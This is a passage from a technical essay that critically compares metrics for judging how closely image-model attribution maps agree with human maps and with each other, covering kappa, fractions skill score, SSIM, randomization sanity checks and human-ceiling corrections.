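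In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan averaged IoU over whole datasets to compare models. They added a second score, the Pointing Game, the share of images in which the model's most important pixel lies inside the human region. In one experiment, they put a colored 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner of images of handwritten digits. The color indicated the digit, and one network learned to rely on it. That network was 99.6 percent accurate when the colors were informative and 46.1 percent accurate when they were random.

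The network's top pixel was in the square in 93.7 percent of images, but its mask's average IoU with the square was only 0.222. An IoU of this size can come from a mask that contains the whole 25-pixel square and 88 other pixels (25/113 = 0.22), or from a mask of five or six pixels, all inside the square. Saliency coverage would be 22 percent in the first case and 100 percent in the second.

Region size also affects the Pointing Game. Bang and colleagues trained three networks to recognize smiles, all with about 92 to 93 percent accuracy. The highest-attribution pixel fell on the mouth in 84 percent of images for the first network, 0.2 percent for the second and 39 percent for the third. When the target region was the skin, which covers most of the face, all three networks scored above 99 percent.

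They then scored 195 ImageNet classifiers, using the boxes drawn around objects as the human regions. These boxes show where an object is but not which parts of it people use. IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 for gradient maps, which they thresholded at one standard deviation above the mean, and from 0.1 to 0.6 for Grad-CAM maps, which they thresholded at 0.5. Some of that difference may be quantity disagreement. If pixel values followed a bell curve, the first threshold would keep 16 percent of them, and IoU with a box covering half the image could not exceed 0.32 even if every kept pixel fell inside the box.

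IoU and the Pointing Game ranked the networks similarly (rank correlation 0.902), and Bang and colleagues consider them interchangeable for comparing models. But both scores need a center-only baseline, because a map that always peaks in the middle would often score a hit in the Pointing Game on ImageNet.

### The case against kappa

Kappa was the standard way for geographers to correct agreement for chance. If $p_o$ is the share of pixels on which two masks agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

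$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The chance term depends only on the sizes of the masks. In pair 1, two unrelated masks would both mark a pixel with probability 0.2 × 0.1 and both leave it unmarked with probability 0.8 × 0.9, so $p_e$ = 0.74. The masks agree on 86 percent of pixels, so kappa is 0.12/0.26 = 0.46, compared with 0.42 for pair 2. Like IoU, kappa does not show that one pair differs mainly in size and the other entirely in position.

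Pontius helped develop kappa but later argued against it. In 2011 he and Millones called five versions of it "useless, misleading and/or flawed" for the uses they had seen, and objected especially to randomness as a baseline. Pontius, Francis and Millones (2025), in *A Call to Interpret Disagreement Components during Classification Assessment*, examined 200 articles that cited the 2011 paper and found that half still used kappa. Pontius's slides include an article that cited the 2011 paper as evidence that kappa is "an excellent statistical parameter".

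Kappa is also hard to interpret because it varies with the size of the marked region. Foody (2020), in *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient*, shows that two maps with two categories can agree on 95 percent of pixels and have a kappa anywhere from −0.026 to 0.900. Kappa is lowest when each mask covers 2.5 percent of the image and the masks do not overlap, and highest when each covers half. Masks of unequal size also lower the maximum possible kappa, to 0.62 in pair 1. *Not All the Same* (2024), on the similarity of video-game levels, therefore reports how far each kappa falls short of its maximum.

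Foody's main objection is that chance agreement is irrelevant to the accuracy of a land-cover map, because a correct label is useful however it came about. This objection does not apply to attribution maps, because researchers often want to know whether a model agrees with people more than two unrelated maps would agree with each other.

His second objection, that kappa uses the wrong model of chance, does apply to attribution maps. Kappa's chance term assumes the masks' positions are independent, so a shared center bias counts as real agreement. The usual standard error also assumes independent pixels, so it is too small for smooth masks.

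A researcher could replace the chance term with the agreement between masks of different images. Suppose these masks overlap on 7 percent of the image in pair 2, instead of the 4 percent used in kappa. Chance agreement then rises from 0.68 to 0.74, and the corrected score falls from 0.42 to 0.28. This change removes the effect of a shared center, but the score still combines quantity and allocation in one number.

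### Near misses

Pixel-by-pixel scores can count a small shift as a complete error. If a model and people both mark a 20-pixel square, but the model's is 10 pixels to the right, IoU is 0.33. At 20 pixels to the right it is zero, the same as if the model had marked the opposite corner. These shifts are small for a 14 by 14 attention map enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, where each cell is 16 pixels wide.

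Models of land use make many errors of this kind. Pontius describes a simulation of land change in the United States in which the errors outnumbered the correctly predicted changes, but most of the errors were changes that the model placed within 4 kilometers of the right location.

Whether a near miss should count as agreement depends on the claim being tested. A 20-pixel shift is negligible if the question is whether a model uses the dog or the grass, but it matters if the question is whether the model uses the dog's eyes or its nose.

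#### Comparing at several resolutions

Costanza's method, from 1989, slides a square window over both maps and compares what it contains, ignoring the arrangement inside the window. Turner, Costanza and Sklar (1989), in *Methods to evaluate the performance of spatial simulation models*, give the fit for windows $w$ cells wide as

$$F_w=\frac{1}{t_w}\sum_{s=1}^{t_w}\left[1-\frac{\sum_i|a_{1i}-a_{2i}|}{2w^2}\right]$$

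where $t_w$ is the number of window positions and $a_{1i}$ and $a_{2i}$ are the numbers of cells of category $i$ in the two maps at position $s$. A window with one forest cell and three marsh cells in one map and two of each in the other has a fit of 0.75.

For two masks, $F_w$ is 1 minus the total disagreement when the window is one pixel. When the window is as large as the image, position no longer matters, and $F_w$ is 1 minus the quantity disagreement. $F_w$ therefore rises from 0.86 to 0.90 for pair 1 and from 0.81 to 1 for pair 2. The curve between these two window sizes shows how large the window must be before the allocation disagreement disappears, and it rises at small window sizes if the errors are near misses.

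Costanza also proposed combining the fits into one weighted average, with weights $e^{-k(w-1)}$ that favor small windows when $k$ is large. Turner and colleagues tested this on small maps with three categories, using a 20 by 20 base map and several others with the same proportions. With equal weights ($k$ = 0), the results were:

| Comparison | Average fit |
|---|---|
| Base map and a copy shifted by two columns | 0.821 |
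| Two random maps | 0.801 |
| Base map and a random map | 0.768 |
| Base map and a clumped map | 0.709 |

The shifted copy scored barely higher than two random maps compared with each other. One reason is that any two maps with the same proportions of categories match well in large windows. The clumped map scored lower than the random one, probably because of autocorrelation. Small windows in a random map contain roughly the overall mixture of categories, while those in a clumped map often contain only one category.

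Turner and colleagues suggested finding the best alignment before comparing shifted maps. For attribution maps, applying one shift to the whole collection could correct a consistent offset caused by enlarging a grid. Choosing a separate shift for each image would be a mistake, because it could align almost any two single-peaked maps.

Agreement on background also raises the fit a lot. If people mark 20 percent of an image, a model that marks nothing has a fit of about 0.80 at every window size.

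#### The fractions skill score

Weather forecasters have a similar problem with rain, since a storm forecast 10 kilometers from where it occurs is still a useful forecast. Roberts and Lean introduced the fractions skill score for such forecasts in 2008. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the fractions of marked pixels in a window around pixel $i$ in the two masks. Then

$$\mathrm{FSS}_w=1-\frac{\sum_i(p_i-q_i)^2}{\sum_ip_i^2+\sum_iq_i^2}$$

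Unmarked background adds nothing to either sum, so an empty mask scores zero instead of 0.80. With one-pixel windows, the score equals F1, which is 0.53 for both pairs of masks. With very large windows, the score depends only on the masks' sizes and approaches 0.8 for pair 1 and 1 for pair 2.

The score also indicates the size of a shift. If each mask contains one thin vertical line and the two lines are $d$ pixels apart, the score is zero until the window width $w$ exceeds $d$, and $1-d/w$ after that. It reaches 0.5 when the window is twice as wide as the shift.

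Chance scores are harder to handle. For unrelated masks without center bias, the average is approximately

$$\frac{2f_Pf_Q}{f_P^2+f_Q^2+v_P+v_Q}$$

where $f_P$ and $f_Q$ are the shares of the image that the masks cover, and $v_P$ and $v_Q$ are the variances of the window fractions. Suppose that both masks cover 20 percent and the window is 10 pixels wide. If each consists of a few regions much larger than the window, unrelated masks score about 0.20. If each consists of scattered single pixels, every window contains close to 20 percent marked pixels, and unrelated masks score 0.96. A scattered mask compared with a clumped one scores 0.33.

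A mask from a grainy gradient map can therefore outscore one from a smooth Grad-CAM map by chance. Smoothness has no such effect on the average Pearson correlation. Forecasters often treat a score above $0.5+f/2$ (0.6 here) as useful, but two unrelated scattered masks would easily exceed that threshold. Interpreting the score requires a mismatched-image curve for each model, computed at the same window sizes.

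With that curve, the fractions skill score is probably the best of these methods for attribution maps. It requires only a threshold, and setting the threshold to keep the same share of pixels in every map removes arbitrary differences in quantity. But averaging over windows blurs the maps, so wide windows also emphasize any shared concentration near the center of the image.

#### Fuzzy kappa

Fuzzy kappa gives partial credit to each cell separately. It takes the cell's category in one map and finds the nearest cell of that category in the other. Credit is 1 if the match is in the same place and falls as the distance to the match grows. The method repeats this with the maps swapped and keeps the lower credit. The average credit across cells replaces $p_o$ in the formula for kappa, and the credit expected by chance replaces $p_e$.

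The original fuzzy kappa calculates chance agreement as if neither map had any autocorrelation, which makes the expected credit too high. If 20 percent of pixels are marked at random, the chance that at least one of a pixel's eight neighbors is marked is $1-0.8^8$ = 83 percent. In a mask with one large region, most pixels outside that region have no marked neighbor. So two smooth maps that appear to agree well can have a negative fuzzy kappa.

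A later version accounts for autocorrelation, so unrelated maps score zero on average. Chance scores still vary widely, and the measure still does not correct for a center bias shared by both maps.

Fuzzy kappa can also give partial credit for similar categories, such as two types of forest. This is valuable for a land-cover map with a dozen categories but has little use for a mask with two. Dividing attribution values into low, medium and high would create more categories, but the cutoffs would be another arbitrary choice.

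These tolerant measures all tend to give higher scores than strict ones. Carl et al. (2017) found this when they compared ordinary accuracy scores for maps of where species occur with versions that take neighboring cells into account. The differences were significant at medium and high autocorrelation. Such an increase is evidence of better agreement only if it exceeds the increase for mismatched images.

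### Continuous maps

#### Lee's L

Lee's L, which Sang-Il Lee proposed in 2001, needs no threshold. It combines Pearson correlation with the idea behind Moran's I. Each pixel's value gives way to a weighted average $\tilde x_i=\sum_jw_{ij}x_j$ of the values around it, with weights that add up to 1:

$$L=\frac{\sum_i(\tilde x_i-\bar x)(\tilde y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

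The numerator uses the averaged maps and the denominator the original ones. If averaging leaves the overall means unchanged, this is the same as

$$L=\sqrt{S_xS_y}\;r_{\tilde x\tilde y}$$

where $r_{\tilde x\tilde y}$ is the correlation between the averaged maps, and $S_x$ and $S_y$ are the shares of each map's variance that remain after averaging.

The eight-pixel strips that illustrated the modifiable areal unit problem show the difference. Their correlation was −0.52 pixel by pixel and 1 after averaging in pairs. Averaging leaves only the broad pattern that the strips share, which accounts for 10/42 = 24 percent of the variance in each strip, so L is 0.24 with the same pairs as neighborhoods.

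L therefore measures how much smooth pattern two maps share, but it does not correct their correlation for autocorrelation. For maps as smooth as noise blurred with σ = 20, averaging over a few neighboring pixels changes almost nothing, so L nearly equals $r$ and varies just as widely across pairs of unrelated maps. Common software tests L against shuffled maps, so a proper test still requires spatial surrogates or mismatched images.

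L also fails to recover agreement that is hidden by noise. In the earlier example of a gradient map with nine times as much noise as signal, averaging 25 pixels raised the correlation with a smooth human map from 0.19 to 0.51. But L still includes the original noise in its denominator. Only 13.6 percent of the model map's variance remains after averaging, so L is only $\sqrt{0.136}$ × 0.51, or 0.19. For grainy attribution maps, the correlation between blurred maps is more useful, provided the researcher reports the blur width.

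#### The structural similarity index

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from image processing, where engineers use it to measure how much compression has damaged a picture. Ecologists and geographers have adopted it for comparing continuous maps. It uses the means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ of the two maps within a small window:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

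The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Without them, the formula is the product of three terms, which compare the local means, compare the local contrasts and measure the local correlation. The overall score is the average over all window positions.

The first two terms make sense when both maps have the same unit, such as animals per square kilometer, but attribution values and click frequencies have different units. If one map is a copy of the other with every value doubled, each of these terms is 0.8 and SSIM is 0.64, although the pattern is identical. Rescaling both maps to the same range helps, but a single extreme pixel can then determine the scale of a whole map.

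Flat background inflates SSIM. Where both maps are zero, only the constants in the formula remain, and they cancel to give a local SSIM of 1. If a click map and a Grad-CAM map are both zero in 70 percent of the windows, the mean SSIM is 0.70 even if the local scores in the other windows average zero.

The local correlation does not adjust for autocorrelation either. Within a window 11 pixels wide, a map with a blur width of 20 is nearly a tilted plane. The correlation between two tilted planes is the cosine of the angle between their slope directions, so in any one window, two unrelated smooth maps are more likely to have a correlation near 1 or −1 than near zero. These values roughly average out to zero over the image when the slopes are unrelated. But two maps that both peak in the middle slope the same way almost everywhere, so their local correlation is close to 1 in nearly every window,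 whatever the image shows.

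## Agreement between two attribution maps of the same image

Researchers also compare attribution maps with each other to find out whether two networks rely on the same parts of a picture, whether two attribution methods agree about one network, or how much a map changes when the network's weights change. Smoothness, center bias and blur distort these similarity scores too. Two maps of the same image also tend to follow its edges and the outline of its object, so they can agree even when one comes from a network that has learned nothing.

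### Why an untrained network marks edges

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, derived the gradient map of a very small network. It slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over a grayscale image $x$, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest to get its output $f$. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1}a_{i+p,\,j+q}\,w_{pq}$$

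where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region, $a$ is the same at every position, so the gradient is the same too. Near an edge, $a$ switches between 0 and 1, and the gradient changes. Random weights produce this pattern as readily as learned ones.

Adebayo and colleagues thought something similar might happen in deeper networks. They compared attribution maps from a trained classifier with the output of an edge detector, which marks abrupt changes in brightness without using a model. The two often looked very much alike, especially for maps from guided backpropagation.

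### Randomizing the weights

To test which attribution methods depend on what a network has learned, Adebayo and colleagues replaced its weights with random numbers and computed the maps again. In the cascading version of the test, they randomized the layers one after another from output to input, leaving each one random. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. In the independent version, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the rest intact.

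At each step they compared the new map with the original using four similarity measures: Spearman correlation of the signed values, Spearman correlation of the absolute values, SSIM, and a score based on histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). To compute the HOG score, they divided each map into cells, recorded the directions in which values change within each cell, and correlated the two maps' records.

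Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as random weights replaced the learned ones. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. For one skeletal X-ray, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same map for a network trained to estimate the patient's age and for one with random weights.

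In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues instead shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorized more than 95 percent of them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned no real connection between digits and labels.

These results are a reason for caution when comparing model maps with human maps. In the study by Langlois and colleagues, maps from the guided-backpropagation family agreed best with human maps, but an untrained network's maps might have agreed nearly as well.

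The result for Grad-CAM depended on the similarity measure. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the guided methods' maps did. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often have large areas of zeros. Both properties raise SSIM regardless of what the network has learned.

### How absolute values change the result

The choice between signed and absolute values mattered most for integrated gradients and for a simpler method, gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. With absolute values, their maps still resembled the originals after many layers had been randomized, whereas the rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as randomization began.

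The multiplication explains the difference. Suppose that 80 percent of the pixels in a picture of a digit are black (value 0), the rest are equally bright, and the picture is multiplied by two unrelated sets of random gradients, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Both products are zero on the background. Their signed values have an average Spearman correlation of 0. Their absolute values agree, but only because of the picture. The average Spearman correlation of the absolute values is 0.98, because every bright pixel outranks every black pixel in both maps, and their Pearson correlation is 0.58 if the gradients are Gaussian.

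*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which examines attributions for a network that models the Earth's weather, avoids Spearman correlation for a similar reason. Each attribution covers only a small area, and the many near-zero values elsewhere would raise the rank correlation without indicating meaningful agreement.

Comparing signed values shows whether two maps agree about evidence for and against a class, but absolute values are the better choice when the question is whether the maps agree about location. In that case, the researcher also has to know how much agreement the image alone produces.

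Adebayo and colleagues estimated chance scores by comparing real gradient-based maps with maps of random noise. The average scores were all within 0.005 of zero. But noise has no edges, so this baseline has the same weakness as shuffled pixels.

### Why noisy maps do well

In these tests, a low similarity score counts in an attribution method's favor, and noise lowers similarity. If both maps contain independent noise with $v$ times the variance of the signal, the correlation between the maps is the correlation between their signals divided by $1+v$. Suppose the signals still correlate at 0.8 after the weights are randomized. A method without noise scores 0.8 and appears to ignore the weights. A method with nine times as much noise variance as signal variance scores 0.08 and appears very sensitive to them, although its signal changed by the same amount. The noise that lowers a gradient map's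 agreement with human maps therefore improves its result here.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved a version of this for SSIM. Among maps with fixed local means and no negative covariance, uncorrelated noise gives the lowest expected absolute score. Setting the covariance to zero in the SSIM formula leaves at most

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

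which is close to zero unless the maps have very little contrast. A method that returned random noise would get a nearly perfect result.

Binder and colleagues compared the randomization test with an occlusion test on three networks. They blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions in each map and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than them in the randomization test.

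The two results are compatible because a map of an object's outline can cover pixels that matter to nearly any trained classifier without showing how one classifier differs from another. Running the same occlusion test on an edge detector's output would show how much of guided backpropagation's success a map made from the image alone could match.

### What randomization leaves in place

Even a perfectly faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers cannot either, so the grass should get a value near zero both before and after randomization.

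Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to survive. Suppose a random neuron receives two groups with the same number of inputs, and every input in one group is at least five times as large as any in the other. A theorem in the Binder and colleagues paper shows that when the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's total matches or exceeds it at most about 6 percent of the time. The regions that excited the lower layers therefore usually dominate the new map too.

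Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of ResNet-34, its class scores were still clearly correlated with the original ones. An attribution map that changed completely would therefore misrepresent how much the network had changed.

They concluded that the test can show whether randomization affects a map at all but cannot rank the methods that pass. They also suggested randomizing from the bottom up, which removes the strong early activations first.

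### When the task hides the difference

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised a different objection, that maps of a trained and a random network may agree because of the task, whatever the attribution method. If a picture contains one digit on a black background, both maps may highlight the digit, since there is nothing else to highlight. ImageNet photographs, with a single object near the middle, may have the same problem.

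They designed tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of what is visible. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the change. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some pictures and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. They also placed pairs of small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from one group of classes. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77 percent accuracy.

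On all three tasks, guided-backpropagation maps from the trained and random networks looked clearly different. On the task with the espresso and baboon, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while the random network's map covered both.

Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on what a network has learned. The evidence is only a set of example maps, so it does not show how strong that dependence is. Nor does it show that the method is informative about ordinary photographs, where its maps barely changed. When maps barely change in a test on photographs with one central object, the test cannot show whether the method is insensitive to what the network has learned or the photographs are unsuited to revealing a difference.

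### Repairing the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two revisions of the model parameter randomization test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, reduces noise by averaging the maps from 50 noisy copies of the image before the comparison. This sharply raised the similarity scores of gradient-based methods and hardly affected guided backpropagation. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

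Efficient MPRT uses no similarity score. It sorts a map's values into bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures the relative increase when all the weights become random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the trained network's map and $\hat e$ is the random network's. The reasoning is that a random network has less to explain, so its map should be less orderly. Guided backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad by this measure, contrary to the 2018 result. Random maps, included as a check, ranked lower than they did under the original test, though not always last.

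But a histogram does not record position. If the trained network's map highlighted a dog and the random network's map highlighted the grass with the same set of values, the score would be zero. Efficient MPRT therefore avoids the bias toward noise by not comparing locations.

Hedström and colleagues also scored each test's reliability from 0 to 1, based on whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. One of the revisions beat the original in all 16 settings, but the averages were close, at 0.65 for Efficient MPRT, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.61 for the original.

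Recent papers still use randomization tests, often with these criticisms in mind. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test as one of several diagnostics. When VGG16's last three layers were randomized, SplitLRP maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, compared with 0.42 for plain gradients. Noise may explain part of the gap, but a correlation of about 1.00 means that SplitLRP's pixel ranking hardly depended on those layers.

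The choice of similarity score also matters. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports greater similarity by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation for the same maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of its bias toward noise and finds an even larger disagreement between two other scores. It tests LIME and KernelSHAP, which divide an image into regions of similar pixels, called superpixels. Both methods hide random sets of superpixels and fit a linear model to the network's responses. When all the network's weights were randomized, the resulting maps had low rank correlations with the original maps on two networks but HOG correlations of about 0.86. The superpixels were computed from the image, so their boundaries stayed the same when the weights changed.

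### Disagreement between attribution methods

Regions that come from the image can also make two attribution methods appear to agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. From the interviews they derived six measures of agreement, four of which use only the $k$ most important of $n$ features.

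The table gives the average each measure would have for two unrelated rankings with random signs, and the scores for LIME and KernelSHAP on 1,449 photographs.

| Measure | What it counts | Chance average | LIME and KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features in common | $k/n$ | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | Those also in the same position | $1/n$ | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | Those in common with the same sign | $k/2n$ | 0.92 |
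| Signed rank agreement | Same feature, position and sign | $1/2n$ | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over chosen features | 0 | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.5 | 0.93 |

Chance can account for much of the feature agreement when there are few features. Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features for a dataset about criminal defendants. Unrelated rankings would average 0.71 there, and no two rankings could score below 0.6. For news articles they used the top 11 of about 44 words, where unrelated rankings would average 0.25. They suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features, but part of any such trend in these scores would come from the drop in chance agreement.

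For the photographs, the superpixels were hand-labeled outlines of objects. A picture with a few objects and a background has few regions to rank, so high feature agreement is again weaker evidence than it seems. The rank correlation of 0.90 is stronger evidence, although LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related methods and used the same regions.

Among methods that rate individual pixels, by contrast, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of just 0.001. Krishna and colleagues concluded that agreement may depend heavily on how finely the image is divided. But the methods also differed, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of the division.

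That effect alone could be large, because averaging over cells reduces pixel noise. If two pixel maps share a broad pattern and each has independent noise with 100 times the pattern's variance, they correlate at about 0.01. The same maps correlate at about 0.72 after averaging over cells of 16 by 16 pixels.

Grouping can also remove a more fundamental source of disagreement. For example, a classifier might add 1 to its score for "dog" only if both eyes are visible, and 0.7 if the nose is visible. Hiding either eye lowers the score by 1, so a method that hides one patch at a time rates each eye above the nose. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which split the joint effect equally, so it gives each eye 0.5 and rates the nose highest. If both eyes lie in one patch, both methods give that patch 1.

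*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* proves that such interactions between groups cause methods to disagree, and reduces the disagreement by choosing groups to fit the model. *GRANITE* (2026) adds that even without interactions, methods can disagree if features are correlated, because the methods differ in what they substitute for a hidden feature.

More agreement does not always mean a better explanation. If a single patch covered the whole image, the maps would agree completely but show nothing about location. Patch boundaries matter as well as patch size. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) changed only how LIME divided images of documents. In the insertion test, where higher is better, boxes around the text scored 0.764, a 4 by 4 grid scored 0.589 and a common superpixel method scored 0.080. Two methods that share unsuitable superpixels could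 therefore agree closely on a poor explanation.

### Controls for shared edges

A mismatched image should not be the only control here, because the chance level it gives excludes agreement due to shared edges. In the example below, the maps of networks A and B each correlate 0.4 with a fixed center pattern and 0.5 with the image's edges, and the two patterns are uncorrelated. What the networks learned adds another 0.10 to their agreement. The map of the untrained copy of B has the same correlations with the center pattern and the edges as B's map.

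| Compared with A's map | From the center | From edges | From learning | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's map of the same image | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| B's map of another image | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Untrained B's map of the same image | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.41 |

Against the mismatched image, the networks appear to agree by 0.35 more than chance. Only 0.10 of that comes from learning.

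An edge detector gives a quick estimate of how much edges contribute to the agreement. The researcher blurs its output to match the attribution maps, then uses it in place of the center map in the partial correlation formula. If both attribution maps correlate at 0.6 with the edge map, a correlation of 0.5 between them falls to about 0.22. This correction can remove real agreement if both networks learned to use the object's outline.

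An untrained network also captures the architecture's effects, such as the fading toward the border that padding causes. It should have the same design and attribution method as the trained network, and be tested with several random initializations. *GNN-VIEW* combines both kinds of control, using five random initializations. It compares the trained network's attributions with the random network's, and both with the input.

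The untrained network's maps should be about as smooth as the trained network's. If they are grainier, they will agree less with any other map, and learning will seem to contribute more than it does. Blurring the grainier maps until the two networks' variograms match reduces this problem. Plotting all the scores against blur width shows whether the conclusion depends on the blur width chosen.

A low similarity score between maps from trained and untrained networks needs its own baseline. The method in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) produces maps that can look like edge detections, so the paper compares maps from trained and fully randomized networks on 100 ImageNet pictures. The average Pearson correlation was 0.278 and the IoU 0.042, which the paper treats as low agreement. But two unrelated masks that each covered 8 percent of the picture would also have an IoU of about 0.042, and a correlation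 of 0.278 could arise because both maps follow the picture's edges or favor its center. Comparing maps of different pictures would help separate these two explanations.

An edge detector and an untrained network are more informative controls when the picture contains two objects, as in Yona and Greenfeld's pictures. In a picture of an espresso and a baboon, each control will tend to mark both objects. If two trained networks both mark only the espresso, their maps will agree with each other more than with either control.

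## Two published findings re-examined

Fel and colleagues compared 84 image classifiers with people, and Christian and colleagues did the same for four captioning models. Both teams concluded that models agree with people to some extent, some more than others, and that the best have come a certain fraction of the way to a human ceiling. The last conclusion depends on how the human ceiling is defined.

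### What a human ceiling measures

Suppose a photograph shows two people. Half of all viewers look only at the person on the left, and the other half look only at the person on the right. Let two of their maps correlate at 1 if they mark the same person and at 0 if they mark different people. Two random viewers then have an average correlation of 0.5. A model that behaves like a viewer, picking one person at random, also scores 0.5 on average. But a map that marks both people equally has a correlation of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with every viewer's map.

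Either number could serve as a human ceiling. A typical person scores 0.5, and no single map can average more than 0.71.

In general, let person $j$'s map be $H_j=T+E_j$, where $T$ is the pattern people share and $E_j$ is whatever is particular to that person. The reliability $R$ is the share of the map's variance that comes from $T$. It equals the correlation between two people's maps. For a model's map $P$,

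$$r(P,H_j)=\sqrt R\;\,r(P,T)$$

The best possible map is $T$ itself, which scores $\sqrt R$. Because $R$, the agreement between two people, is less than 1, $\sqrt R$ is higher than $R$, and the gap is wide when people's maps are noisy. If $R = 0.25$, the best map scores 0.5, which is 200 percent of $R$.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The individual parts $E_j$ have the same variance for everyone, and they are unrelated to one another, to $T$ and to the model's map.
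- $R$ is the same for every image. If it is 0.1 for half of the images and 0.4 for the rest, the average $R$ is 0.25 and its square root 0.50, but the best average score is only 0.47.
- The score is a Pearson correlation. For Spearman correlation the formula is approximate.

$T$ also includes anything people share for uninteresting reasons, such as a center bias or a constant error in the eye tracker. $E_j$ includes real differences between people as well as noise. $R$ is the right benchmark for testing whether a model resembles a person as closely as another person does. Dividing the model's score by $\sqrt R$ shows how much of the shared pattern the model has captured.

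Many studies compare the model with an average of several people's maps, which is less noisy than one person's. To estimate the reliability of that average, researchers split the people into two halves and correlate the halves' average maps. Each half has twice the noise variance of the full average, so if the halves correlate at $h$, the reliability of the full average is

$$R=\frac{2h}{1+h}$$

Psychologists call this the Spearman–Brown formula.

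### Image classifiers and ClickMe maps

Fel and colleagues averaged the ClickMe players' maps for each image and compared the average with each network's gradient map. Most of the 84 networks were ordinary convolutional classifiers. The others included vision transformers, self-supervised networks and networks trained to resist noise or deliberately misleading changes to the image. The team chose plain gradients because they work on every network and have no settings to tune.

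The study divided each network's average rank correlation by 0.66, the average correlation between two random halves of the players over 1,000 splits. With $h$ = 0.66, the reliability of the full average is 1.32/1.66 = 0.80, and the best possible score is √0.80 = 0.89. The table recalculates the published percentages using this higher ceiling.

| Network | Published score | Rank correlation | Share of the 0.89 ceiling |
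|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, the best ordinary network | 38% | 0.25 | 28% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 28.7% | 0.19 | 21% |
| ConvNeXt, the most accurate network | 22% | 0.15 | 16% |
| ViT trained on human maps | 72.6% | 0.48 | 54% |

The conversion multiplies every score by 0.74, so it lowers the scores without changing their ranking. It is approximate, because most images had only two or three players and three players cannot form equal halves. But it fits the ClickMe study of 2018, in which two single players correlated at 0.58. From that figure, groups of about 1.4 players each would correlate at 0.66. On the published scale, 100 percent is therefore the agreement between two groups of one or two players each.

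#### Agreement beyond a fixed map

As a control, Fel and colleagues scored the average ClickMe map on images left out of the average. Only 42 of the 84 networks scored higher.

That is good evidence that those 42 networks respond to image content partly as people do. If a network's maps were unrelated to what the images show, its expected score would depend only on how well its average map matches the average human map, so it could not be expected to beat the average human map itself. The other 42 networks may also respond partly as people do, but only a comparison with their own mismatched-image scores would show it.

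The control also raises a question about how the team prepared the maps. The average map must have scored below 0.25, since DenseNet121 beat it. But the mismatched-image figures from 2018 imply about 0.42 for a fixed map. The 2018 team blurred its maps with a wide kernel, and a difference in blur could explain the gap. Serre Lab's *Training*, the documentation for the released code, shows that the human maps load at 224 by 224 pixels. On the project's page, Fel and colleagues mention a Gaussian blur only as a way to improve the displayed maps. If they scored the gradients without blurring them, differences in how grainy each network's gradients are would strongly affect the scores.

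#### Does alignment fall as accuracy rises?

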